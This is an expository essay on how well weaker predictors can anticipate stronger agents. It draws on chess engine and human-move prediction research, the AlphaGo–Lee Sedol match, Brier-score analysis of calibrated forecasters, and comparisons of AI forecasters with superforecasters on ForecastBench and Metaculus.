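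Being stronger does not guarantee good predictions either. The strongest Leela and the deepest Stockfish chose the same move in only 47 per cent of positions, though both play far better than any of the people in the study. Some of these disagreements must come from positions with several good moves. Among the Maia models, agreement falls as the gap in skill grows, from 79 per cent between Maia 1100 and Maia 1300 to 65 per cent between Maia 1100 and Maia 1900. This fall does not support Vinge's Principle, because agreement is symmetrical. Maia 1900's choice predicts Maia 1100's move no better than Maia 1100's choice predicts Maia 1900's.

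A more direct test comes from small networks that Monroe and colleagues trained to copy Leela. The networks had to predict, without searching, the move that a full version of Leela chose after searching. The best, with about 4 million parameters, was right in 58.5 per cent of positions and the worst in 56.6 per cent. When the networks played each other, the best came out 83 Elo points above the worst. This roughly fits a graded version of Vinge's Principle, in which better prediction of a strong player goes with better play. One of the four networks fits less well, since it predicted slightly better than the worst but played no better.

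The same network correctly predicted the result (win, draw or loss) of 89 per cent of Leela's games against itself. A network of similar size that Monroe and colleagues trained on human games predicted 55.4 per cent of the moves and 62.8 per cent of the results. So Leela's moves were only slightly easier to predict than people's, but its results were much easier to predict. This seems to be good evidence for the part of Vingean uncertainty that says we can predict what a smarter agent will achieve. But if most of Leela's games against itself end in draws, a network could score well by always predicting a draw. That would work less well on human games, because people of equal rating draw less often.

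### When better players are easier to predict

The predictor's effect on accuracy is clearest when models of different strengths predict people's moves. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on three groups of Lichess players, ordered from least to most skilled. The table gives the percentage of moves each model predicted correctly.

| Predictor | Skilled players | Advanced players | Master players |
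|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Strongest Stockfish tested | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Strongest Leela tested | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Maia 1100 predicts stronger players less accurately than weaker ones, while Stockfish and Leela predict stronger players more accurately. Maia-2, a single network that receives both players' ratings as inputs, predicts well at all skill levels. We would conclude from the first row alone that skill makes people harder to predict, and from the third alone that it makes them easier to predict.

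Even so, Stockfish predicts the Master group's moves slightly less accurately than Maia 1100, a much weaker player. A predictor can make up for playing weaker chess by knowing how people choose moves, as Yudkowsky expected when he said that predicting Kasparov's mistakes was a problem of psychology.

The likely explanation for the engines' figures is that better players find the best move more often, and a strong engine can identify that move. A user's analysis on Lichess supports the first part of this explanation. It sampled 35,000 games by players rated from 400 to 2600 and compared their moves with the choices of Stockfish 17.1. Average precision rose with rating throughout that range. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that their models generally predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, and did better when the best move was much better than the second best.

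Regan's statistical model shows how the two facts connect. Let δ be the amount by which a move is worse than the best one, according to a strong engine. In the simplest form of the model, the probability of that move divided by the probability of the best move is

exp(−(δ/s)^c).

A smaller s describes a player who can sense smaller differences in value, and a larger c makes serious blunders rarer. A move that is worse by s is about 37 per cent as likely as the best move. As a player improves and s shrinks, the best move becomes more likely, so a predictor who knows the engine's values will be right more often, but one without them can't tell which move has become more likely. When two moves are tied for best, δ is zero for both and they stay equally likely, however strong the player becomes.

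*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* uses formulas of this kind to rate people by their moves instead of their results. Regan and Haworth say that the engine should ideally be a "relatively omniscient" guide. This description is fair because the engine doesn't find every consequence of a position, but it finds so many more than the players do that its values can be treated as correct when judging their moves.

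Regan uses the model to detect cheating. One case involved four games at the 2010 chess Olympiad in which, according to an accomplice's later confession, a grandmaster received most of his moves from a computer. The model predicted that he would match the engine Rybka on 60.1 per cent of 71 moves, plus or minus 10.7 percentage points, and he matched it on 71.8 per cent. This result is barely statistically significant, and Regan mentions a rumour that the moves came from a different engine. His measure of the size of errors gave a stronger result. A predictor that can consult one superhuman engine may still miss many of another engine's moves, yet be quite sure that the play is superhuman.

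Monroe and colleagues explain more fully why skill affects predictability, using Maia-3, a network that predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves. They distinguish uncertainty that no model could remove from uncertainty that a better model could. Weak players are inconsistent, which the researchers think limits accuracy to around 50 per cent, and larger networks hardly improve it. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are more sophisticated. Larger networks improve accuracy several times as much for these players.

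The benefit of larger networks has been measured, but the ceiling is inferred from slowing progress, and a new kind of input could still raise it. Monroe and colleagues also leave open whether the best possible accuracy keeps rising with skill, because the accuracy of their own model, Maia-3, drops for players rated above 2600. The very best players might be inherently less predictable, or Maia-3 might only be too weak to predict their moves.

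Some evidence favours the second reading. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that letting Maia search ahead made its predictions of amateurs' moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, presumably because search finds things that amateurs miss. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested a later model, Allie, which predicts 55.7 per cent of moves. Search improved its predictions, but only for players rated about 2300 and above. Predicting experts' moves apparently requires some of the calculation that experts do.

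Knowing a player's circumstances also improves prediction. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, gave a network of the same type as Maia-3 the time left on each player's clock. On recent games, excluding moves made in time trouble, their network predicted 57.9 per cent of moves and Maia-3 57.5 per cent. When players had less than 5 per cent of their time left, the lead grew to almost five percentage points. In such positions, people made serious mistakes on 11.6 per cent of moves. A smaller version of the network with clock information made them at almost the same rate, 11.4 per cent, while a version without it made them on only 9.5 per cent.

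*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-coded textbook advice on openings, such as controlling the centre and castling early. It reports a 25 per cent improvement over Maia in predicting intermediate players' moves. The gain is hard to compare with the figures above because the system judges whether a player would choose each candidate move, and because it covers the opening, which most other researchers leave out.

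The predictors in all this work are programs, so we can still only infer how well a person who tried hard could predict a superhuman engine's moves. The nearest human test is "Solitaire Chess", a magazine column by Bruce Pandolfini that Regan describes. The reader covers up a game and guesses one side's moves, scoring perhaps six points for the best move, four for a decent alternative and one for a premature attack. A total of 80 points indicates a player rated about 1800, and 150 a grandmaster. The scale is informal and rewards good moves as well as correct guesses, but it is based on the assumption that stronger players are better at guessing strong moves.

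### Predicting experts without playing like them

The proof behind Vinge's Principle allows a predictor to be right most of the time and still play much worse than the agent. Allie is such a predictor. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of it play thousands of games on Lichess. One version drew each move at random from Allie's forecast of what a person with the opponent's rating would do, which makes it a real counterpart of RandomBlue. It scored 11.1 per cent against players rated above 2400. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136, 364 points below the players it was imitating.

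Another version always played the move it predicted to be most likely for a player rated 2500. It did better, but it performed at a rating of only 2260 against the same opponents and lost 75 per cent of its games against players rated above 2400.

Zhang and colleagues let Allie search ahead, for longer in positions where a person would think for longer. Its performance rating against opponents rated 2500 rose to 2528, but its overall accuracy at predicting moves rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. The moves that decide games evidently have little effect on average accuracy, so a person who could predict most of an engine's moves might still have no idea how it would win.

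### Solved endings and drawn games

Computers have solved every chess ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, by working backwards from the final positions. The resulting tables give the result of each position with best play and show which moves preserve it. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and no human player can explain most of the steps. Yet a beginner with the tables can predict that a winning position will be won, whoever is defending, provided that the winning side plays without error. The beginner can often predict the next move too, except when several moves keep the win.

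Games between two excellent players usually end in a draw, which complicates the claim that ability makes victory predictable. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg recall AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, lost none and drew the rest, though some critics disputed the conditions. AlphaZero scored 64 per cent, which is the expected score for a player rated 100 points higher, according to *depth of satisficing* (2015), a blog post on computer analysis of chess. Forecasting an AlphaZero win in every game would have been wrong 72 times, while forecasting only that it would not lose would have been right every time.

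The same post estimated that perfect play corresponds to a rating below 3500. If so, an engine rated 3400 on that scale would score at least 36 per cent against a perfect opponent, mostly through draws, and further improvement by the stronger side could not make its victory much more certain. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, two perfect players would draw every game, so the result would be completely predictable. The Elo formula gives each of them an expected score of 0.50, the same as for two equally rated beginners, even though either beginner could win.

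Because games between top engines often end in draws, testers now start them from unbalanced positions. Monroe and colleagues did this to compare an older version of Leela with one using their new network, playing 2,000 games at each of three speeds. At the fastest speed the new version won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. At the slowest it won 779, lost 190 and drew 1,031. Even from openings chosen to favour one side, about half the games were draws, and the share rose as the engines had more time to think. The new version was over 100 Elo points stronger, but a forecast that it would win a particular game would have been wrong more often than not.

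### Starting without a queen or a knight

An engine can also give its opponent a handicap, called odds, by starting without one of its pieces. The engine has the same aim and skill as before, but the changed starting position affects whether it can win.

Without a queen, even the best engine would probably lose to a grandmaster with plenty of time to think. It would still be the favourite against a casual player, who would make enough mistakes to lose that advantage. A knight is worth much less than a queen, so an engine missing only a knight could beat considerably stronger opponents. For any handicap, there should be some level of opponent at which the result is close to a coin toss. Enthusiasts have trained versions of Leela for handicap games, and these win many fast games against strong players on Lichess.

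We can't work out that level from the engine's ordinary rating, because the rating is based on games with a full set of pieces. A predictor would need results from handicap games, and would have to know how much time the players had, because people blunder more when they are short of time. The engine's moves would still be about as hard to predict as ever. A spectator could therefore be equally poor at predicting the engine's moves in two games, yet confident that it would win one and lose the other.

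### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

The predictor can also improve. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's answers to puzzles built on the same ideas, and finally attempted a new set. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the final set than in the first. Tang and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that AlphaZero contains chess knowledge that people lacked but can learn.

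Four players and a few puzzles are too few to establish how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. The researchers also selected ideas that seemed teachable, so the scores don't measure how often a grandmaster could name AlphaZero's move in an ordinary game. But a grandmaster who can't foresee a move today may be able to after a few hours of study, since at least some of AlphaZero's moves surprised the players because nobody had yet explained the idea behind them.

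## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: what a surprising move shows

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won 4–1. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Professional players watching the match had to judge AlphaGo's surprising moves in public before anyone had explained the ideas behind them, as spectators usually do. An apparent mistake in the second game turned out to be a sound move, but those in the fourth game were real mistakes.

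Lee's own forecast was wrong. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 about five months earlier. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, Lee judged from those games that the program played like a top amateur, and he predicted that he would crush it. But DeepMind had kept training AlphaGo since then, with Fan Hui as an adviser, so the public evidence of its ability was out of date. Google, which owns DeepMind, wrote afterwards that the result had surprised everyone, including its own team.

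### Move 37

AlphaGo's surprising move in the second game was a shoulder hit, in which a player places a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone to limit its influence. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, as Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu* recounts. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that they almost unanimously said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply.

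DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. According to Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, the number comes from AlphaGo's imitation policy, which had learned from about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server and gives each move the probability that such a player would choose it. The figure is therefore an action forecast about people, not about AlphaGo. With 36 stones already played, a random choice among the empty points would have landed on this one about once in 325 tries, so the imitation policy rated the move about thirty times less likely than chance. It presumably gave similar ratings to many points that really were bad.

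AlphaGo could still choose the move because it did more than copy people. The imitation policy suggested moves to examine, and a search followed them a limited number of moves ahead. A second network, the value network, estimated the chance of winning from each resulting position. It had learned from 30 million games that an improved policy played against itself. A high estimate could outweigh a low rating from the imitation policy.

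Lee resigned when he was more than ten points behind. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that his team was not very confident towards the end, because the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning, but that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances rose through the second half. In this game the program forecast the outcome better than the commentators did.

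The win does not prove that move 37 was good, since AlphaGo could have made a mistake and recovered. It seems to have done that in the fifth game. The British Go Association describes a clear mistake by AlphaGo in one corner, which commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, valued at about five points, but AlphaGo still won. Better evidence for move 37 comes from KataGo, a later Go program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

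Soha also says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo may have foreseen this, but it may also have steered later play to make use of a stone that was already there.

### Move 78 and the mistakes after it

AlphaGo won the third game and held a strong position for the first half of the fourth. Then Lee played move 78, to which Google assigns the same 1 in 10,000 chance. According to Hassabis in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move. Its estimate of its own chances stayed at around 70 per cent until move 87, when it fell sharply. Hassabis had first tweeted that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well. He explained in a second tweet, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), that by this he meant only the output of the value network.

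IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016) describes the commentators also wondering whether AlphaGo's unexpected moves were errors or an unusual strategy that would win again. ZME Science (2016) reported that they would normally have called some of these moves mistakes, but held back because AlphaGo had already won with extremely unusual moves. In this game, the moves they would have called mistakes were indeed mistakes.

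Move 78 may not have been as strong as it looked. Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that Redmond went over the game carefully and became convinced that the move didn't work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) likewise found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after it. So Lee probably won because AlphaGo answered badly, and the low probability of his move may help explain the bad answer. The imitation policy guided the search, so AlphaGo had probably done little search of lines that began with move 78.

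Some of the odd moves near the end may instead have been reasonable long shots. The British Go Association says AlphaGo played them when it estimated that it was behind, seemingly to test Lee, and that they lost points. As Dean notes, the only reward in Go is for winning or losing the game. A program trained on that reward gains nothing by losing narrowly, so it may reasonably try a long shot that loses points when it fails. A spectator who assumed the program was trained to maximize points would count every failed attempt as a blunder. This doesn't explain move 79, which AlphaGo played while its estimated chance of winning was still high.

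### Weighing an apparent mistake

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a spectator should change their mind after such a move. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound machine plays an apparent mistake 2 per cent of the time, because experts sometimes miss the point of a good move, and that a faulty machine does so 30 per cent of the time. If f is the probability of a fault before the move, the probability afterwards is

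0.30f / (0.30f + 0.02(1 − f)).

If f is 5 per cent, 500 of every 10,000 machines are faulty. Of these, 150 play an apparent mistake, as do 190 of the 9,500 sound machines. The chance that a machine that plays such a move is faulty is therefore 150 out of 340, or 44 per cent. If f is only 0.5 per cent, 15 faulty machines and 199 sound ones play such a move, and the chance is 7 per cent.

A spectator with the first prior should think the machine almost as likely to be faulty as sound. With the second prior, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the machine is sound and the spectator has missed something. In both cases, the move multiplies the odds of a fault by 15, so it lowers trust in the machine. An apparent mistake can still improve the spectator's opinion of the machine's position, as Deep Blue's queen sacrifice did and RandomBlue's did not, but only if earlier evidence has made a fault unlikely.

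A second apparent mistake could overturn even strong trust in the machine. If it were independent of the first, a prior probability of 0.5 per cent that the machine is faulty would rise to 53 per cent after the two moves. But a sound machine following one deep plan may play several odd-looking moves in a row, which would make the second move much weaker evidence of a fault.

The 2 per cent figure should also rise the further the machine is above its spectators, because they may fail to understand more of its good moves. If a sound machine looked mistaken 10 per cent of the time, a prior of 5 per cent would rise only to 14 per cent. If sound and faulty machines looked mistaken equally often, the spectators could learn nothing from apparent mistakes and would have to wait for the result.

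The fault must have depended on the position on the board as well as on the program. A contributor to the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* passed on a developer's statement that the team was using the same version of AlphaGo for the whole match. If so, the program that went wrong in the fourth game was the one that had played move 37 three days earlier. The position was different, and AlphaGo's three wins were little evidence of how it would handle this one.

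Justifying a prior as low as 0.5 per cent takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine goes wrong in fewer than 0.5 per cent of positions, someone would have to check about 600 randomly chosen positions and find no faults. At around 75 moves per player, that is eight games. Before move 37, AlphaGo had completed six official games against professionals, and an earlier version had played five of them.

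A good opponent chooses positions deliberately. Redmond told Garlock that Lee had been trying since the second game to take territory early and invade AlphaGo's area at the last minute, and that this finally worked in the fourth game. Amateurs later beat superhuman Go programs with a trick they had learned, so a high rating does not guarantee a win against every opponent.

### Was move 37 inevitable?

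A blog post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), divides this question into two. The first is whether another AlphaGo, trained from scratch, would necessarily have played the same move in the same position. The post's answer is no, because several parts of the training involved chance, including the choice of earlier versions for the program to play against. A second AlphaGo might never have tried moves of this kind in its games against itself, and so never have learned their value.

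The second question is whether the AlphaGo that played Lee would have repeated the move if it had faced the position again. Its value network would have given the same scores, but the post argues that the search also involved chance and might have missed a move that the imitation policy rated so low.

These arguments show that AlphaGo could have played something else, but not how likely that was. KataGo's analysis is slight evidence against them. DeepMind had no part in training KataGo, yet KataGo's preferred line differed from AlphaGo's by only one exchange, so the move may have been easier to find than the post suggests. Whether a forecast that KataGo would play the shoulder hit was right also depends on the timing it specified, since KataGo would not have played the move immediately but probably would have played it soon.

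AlphaGo didn't need move 37 to beat Lee, since it won three other games without it. DeepMind also didn't need human games to train a strong player. AlphaGo Zero, a successor, learned without them and beat an older version 100–0 after three days, as SMARTmania reports. Another training run of the original AlphaGo would therefore probably have produced a program that also won the match, even if it chose different moves throughout. The result of a single game is less certain, because a second AlphaGo might have answered move 78 correctly or had a weakness that Lee found sooner.

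### What human players learned

Hassabis published remarks by the Korean commentator Song Taegon, who said after the fourth game that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad. Redmond, reviewing a game by a later version of AlphaGo called Master, said that it "plays the move that we thought to be bad" and makes it work, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AGA Master Review Series* (2017).

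Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in professional games, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. For more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, they used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after the program's own choice. The professionals' decisions improved significantly once superhuman programs existed. Moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games became more common, and were associated with better decisions than new moves had been in the past. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since a player who memorizes a program's openings will also score well on this measure.

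A network trained on today's professional games would probably give a move like move 37 a much higher probability than 1 in 10,000. The original figure reflected how strong players played before they had seen AlphaGo.

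## Expert forecasters: unpredictable estimates, predictable accuracy

An expert forecaster acts by stating a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, just as a chess engine acts by moving a piece. An action forecast is then a guess at the probability she will state, and an outcome forecast is a guess at how accurate her probabilities will be. The relation between the two is easier to study here than in chess because, for a calibrated expert, it follows from a few lines of algebra.

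### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose the event's real chance is q and the expert says r. Her expected score is

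q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

She can't do anything about the first term, and the second is zero only if she says q. If she believes 70 per cent but says 90 to sound decisive, she should expect to lose 0.04. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. An outsider who knows the rule knows what a forecaster who cares about her score is trying to do, just as someone who knows the rules of chess knows what a player is trying to do. The outsider can be less sure of this in a contest that pays only the winner, because a forecaster who gambles on extreme probabilities may have a better chance of finishing first.

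If she is calibrated, her expected score on the questions where she says p is p(1 − p), or p − p². Over all her questions, the average of p is the base rate b, the share of the events that happen. The average of p² is b² plus the variance of her forecasts. Subtracting one from the other gives

average score = b(1 − b) − variance of her forecasts.

The first term is the score of someone who always states the base rate. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973), a meteorology paper, gives a more general version that also covers uncalibrated forecasters. It has three parts: the uncertainty of the events, a penalty for poor calibration (reliability), and a credit for telling one case from another (resolution). For a calibrated forecaster, the penalty is zero and the credit equals the variance of her forecasts.

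DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) called one calibrated forecaster more refined than another if someone who heard only the first's forecasts could imitate the second's using a random device. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, since each forecaster may know things the other doesn't. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the idea to proper scoring rules in general and shows that being better informed in this sense improves the resolution part of the score.

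### Three forecasters at a base rate of 30 per cent

Suppose three forecasters answer the same long list of questions, and 30 per cent of the events happen. The first knows only this rate and always says 30 per cent. The second, who is better informed, says 10 per cent on two-thirds of the questions and 70 per cent on the rest, and she is calibrated on both groups. The third says 100 per cent for every event that happens and 0 per cent for every event that doesn't.

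| Forecaster says | Variance of her forecasts | Average score | Variance of her score on one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 per cent | 0 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 10 or 70 per cent | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.053 |
| 0 or 100 per cent | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

An outsider who knows how each forecaster behaves but has no information about the next question can name the first forecaster's estimate exactly. For the second and third, the guess that minimises his average squared error is 30 per cent, which neither ever gives. He misses the second's estimate by 20 or 40 percentage points and the third's by 30 or 70. The same spread in their estimates that makes his guesses worse also improves their scores. If he trusts a forecaster's calibration, he should therefore expect her average score to be better the further off his guesses at her estimates are likely to be.

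This depends on measuring his error by distance. If he had to name the exact figure instead, he could always say "10 per cent" for the second forecaster and be right on two-thirds of the questions, or always say "0" for the third and be right on 70 per cent. By this measure, the perfect forecaster is slightly easier to guess, though her estimates lie further apart.

The argument for Vinge's Principle also applies here. Anyone who could predict the second forecaster's estimate on every question could submit the same estimates and score 0.13. The counterpart to RandomBlue is a computer that outputs 10 per cent with probability two-thirds and 70 per cent with probability one-third, regardless of the question. The outsider makes the same forecast for the computer's next number as for the second forecaster's. But the computer's numbers have no connection with the events, so their variance is added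 to the 0.21 instead of subtracted from it. The computer scores 0.29 on average, which is worse than someone who always says 30 per cent.

Unlike the club player's forecasts for Deep Blue, the outsider's forecasts of the expert's estimates are consistent with his forecast of her score, and he can derive one from the other. In this example he lacks information that even a logically omniscient outsider would lack. Real experts may also be better at drawing conclusions from news that everyone has read, and the formula treats both advantages alike.

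### One question and many

A forecaster with a better average score can have a less certain score on any one question. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores either 0.09 or 0.49. The better-informed forecaster can score as little as 0.01, but if an event she called 10 per cent likely happens, she scores 0.81. The variance of the score on one question (last column of the table) rises from 0.034 to 0.053 as the forecaster becomes better informed, and falls to zero only when she is perfect. A predictable score is not a sign of skill, since someone who says 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 every time.

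When the first two forecasters answer the same question, the better-informed one does worse one time in six. Her lead averages 0.08 points per question, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Over 36 unrelated questions, the standard deviation of her average lead falls to 0.04, and she finishes ahead about 98 per cent of the time. If her expected lead were 0.02 with the same standard deviation per question, she would need 576 unrelated questions for the same chance of finishing ahead. Ten questions about the same election provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, because one surprise can decide them all.

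Breadth, the last of the four conditions for an outcome forecast, therefore matters here too. Predicting that she will beat the base rate over the next few hundred questions reveals less about any particular answer, but it is much safer than predicting that she will beat it on the next question, which will often be wrong.

### Deferring to an expert

Suppose the outsider trusts the second forecaster enough to adopt whatever probability she gives. Before she speaks, he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she will say 10 per cent and a one-third chance that she will say 70 per cent. His own probability must then be 30 per cent, the average of what she might say, weighted by how likely she is to say it. If it were 50 per cent, he would expect her answer to lower it by 20 points on average, so he should lower it now.

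He can still predict that her answer is twice as likely to lower his estimate as to raise it. But a rise would be 40 points and a fall only 20, so the change he expects on average is zero, even though he knows his estimate will change.

Good calibration alone doesn't justify an outsider in adopting an expert's probability as his own. If she gives a minister a 70 per cent chance of staying in office and he has just seen the resignation letter, he shouldn't adopt her figure, however good her record is. He should adopt it only if the event is 70 per cent likely given both her estimate and everything he knows. If two experts disagree, he has to combine their figures, which means judging how much each knows that the other doesn't.

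A familiar version of this argument concerns market prices. In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965), the economist Samuelson showed that in a fairly general model the next change in a price is uncorrelated with earlier changes. He assumed that the price of a futures contract on any day is what traders expect the commodity to cost on the delivery date, given what they know that day. The average of tomorrow's possible expectations is today's expectation, so the expected price change is zero. A series with this property is called a martingale. If anyone could predict a rise, traders would buy at once and the price would rise today. Samuelson also covered a slightly more general case, in which the price grows by a constant percentage on average.

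Suppose a contract that pays one dollar if the event in our example happens is trading at 30 cents. When traders learn what the second forecaster knows, the price moves to 10 or 70 cents, and when the question is settled, it moves to zero or a dollar. With prices in dollars, the squared changes average 0.08 for the first move and 0.13 for the second. These averages always add up to 0.21, whatever the traders learn along the way. So by this measure, a better-informed market moves as much on average as a poorly informed one, but more of the movement happens early and less happens when the question is settled.

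Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, pointed out that asset prices in a competitive market need not be martingales. For instance, if investors want a reward for bearing risk, a price can rise on average even though nobody has overlooked anything.

### When the expert is not calibrated

Suppose the second forecaster distinguishes between the questions as well as before but is overconfident, saying 0 per cent instead of 10 and 90 per cent instead of 70. The variance of her forecasts rises from 0.08 to 0.18. An outsider who assumed she was calibrated would expect her to score 0.03 on average. She would actually average 0.15, slightly worse than with her original forecasts. Extreme estimates from an expert with no track record are therefore weak evidence of skill.

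The outsider can use her record to correct her forecasts, reading her 0 as 10 per cent and her 90 as 70. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistics can in principle always correct poor reliability but cannot improve resolution. For example, relabelling the first forecaster's "30 per cent" will not separate the events that happen from those that don't. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that this kind of correction, called recalibration, improved the Brier scores of bots (automated forecasters, mostly built on large language models) by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

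Good calibration, however, does not show that someone is an expert. Foster and Hart (2022) argue that a forecaster can always make her calibration error as small as she likes, whatever she knows, and that a test of expertise should use the Brier score instead. Her confidence in her own calibration does not show expertise either. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that any forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with each other expects to be well calibrated, even if she turns out to be badly wrong. An outsider therefore has to look at her results.

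### Human forecasting tournaments

The best-known results come from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had many volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

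This is a result about resolution, and a large one, since the superforecasters were forecasting five times as far ahead. Someone who knew the two groups' records could have predicted which would score better on a new batch of similar questions, but could not have worked out from those records what a superforecaster would say about any one of them. The comparison also shows that an outsider can't assume an expert is equally accurate everywhere, because even the superforecasters' score depends on how far ahead they have to look.

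Forecasters' accuracy also depends on how they work. *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, reports that teams consistently did better than individuals in the project's randomised trials. A forecaster's record from working in a team and updating often may be a poor guide to how well she will do alone with one attempt.

### ForecastBench and the market price

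AI forecasters provide a much larger set of results. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems about future events. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it has two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates dataset questions from sources such as economic databases. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on the benchmark and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101.

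By July 2026 the gap had largely closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked was from Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear about 41 per cent of the time. Extending a straight line through earlier results had given a parity date of November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. This forecast of the average score was only a few months out, though its two-year interval allowed for a wide range of dates.

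The institute's comparison relies on superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts for the difference statistically, but it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the result, objects that those forecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their predictions. It doubts that the results show how superforecasters normally perform.

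Its second objection bears more directly on whether single estimates are predictable. On market questions, ForecastBench had shown GPT-4.5 the current market price, and the model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. The model added so little to the price that an outsider who could also see it could have guessed the forecasts almost exactly.

Copying the market price is a reasonable strategy. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were one of Cassi's systems and the median superforecaster. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about deference, because the price already reflects much of what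 well-informed people think. A forecaster may therefore rank highly on these questions because it sensibly left the price unchanged.

Good Judgment gives one case in which its forecasters differed from the market. In September 2025 they were 100 per cent sure that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and that of an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dipped below 90. The Fed did cut rates, and the superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.01 better than that of someone who had said 90 per cent. If the Fed had not cut rates, they would have scored 1 and the other forecaster 0.81. One such success is hardly any evidence of better judgement, and only a long run of them could show that the extra confidence was justified.

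### Metaculus: teams, ranks and single answers

Metaculus compares bots with people on the same new questions. The human team has ten Pros, forecasters Metaculus selects for their excellent records on the platform, and the bot team combines the ten best bots. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to what actually happened by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the true answer about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and zero means that the two teams did equally well. The table uses the averages from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

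| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

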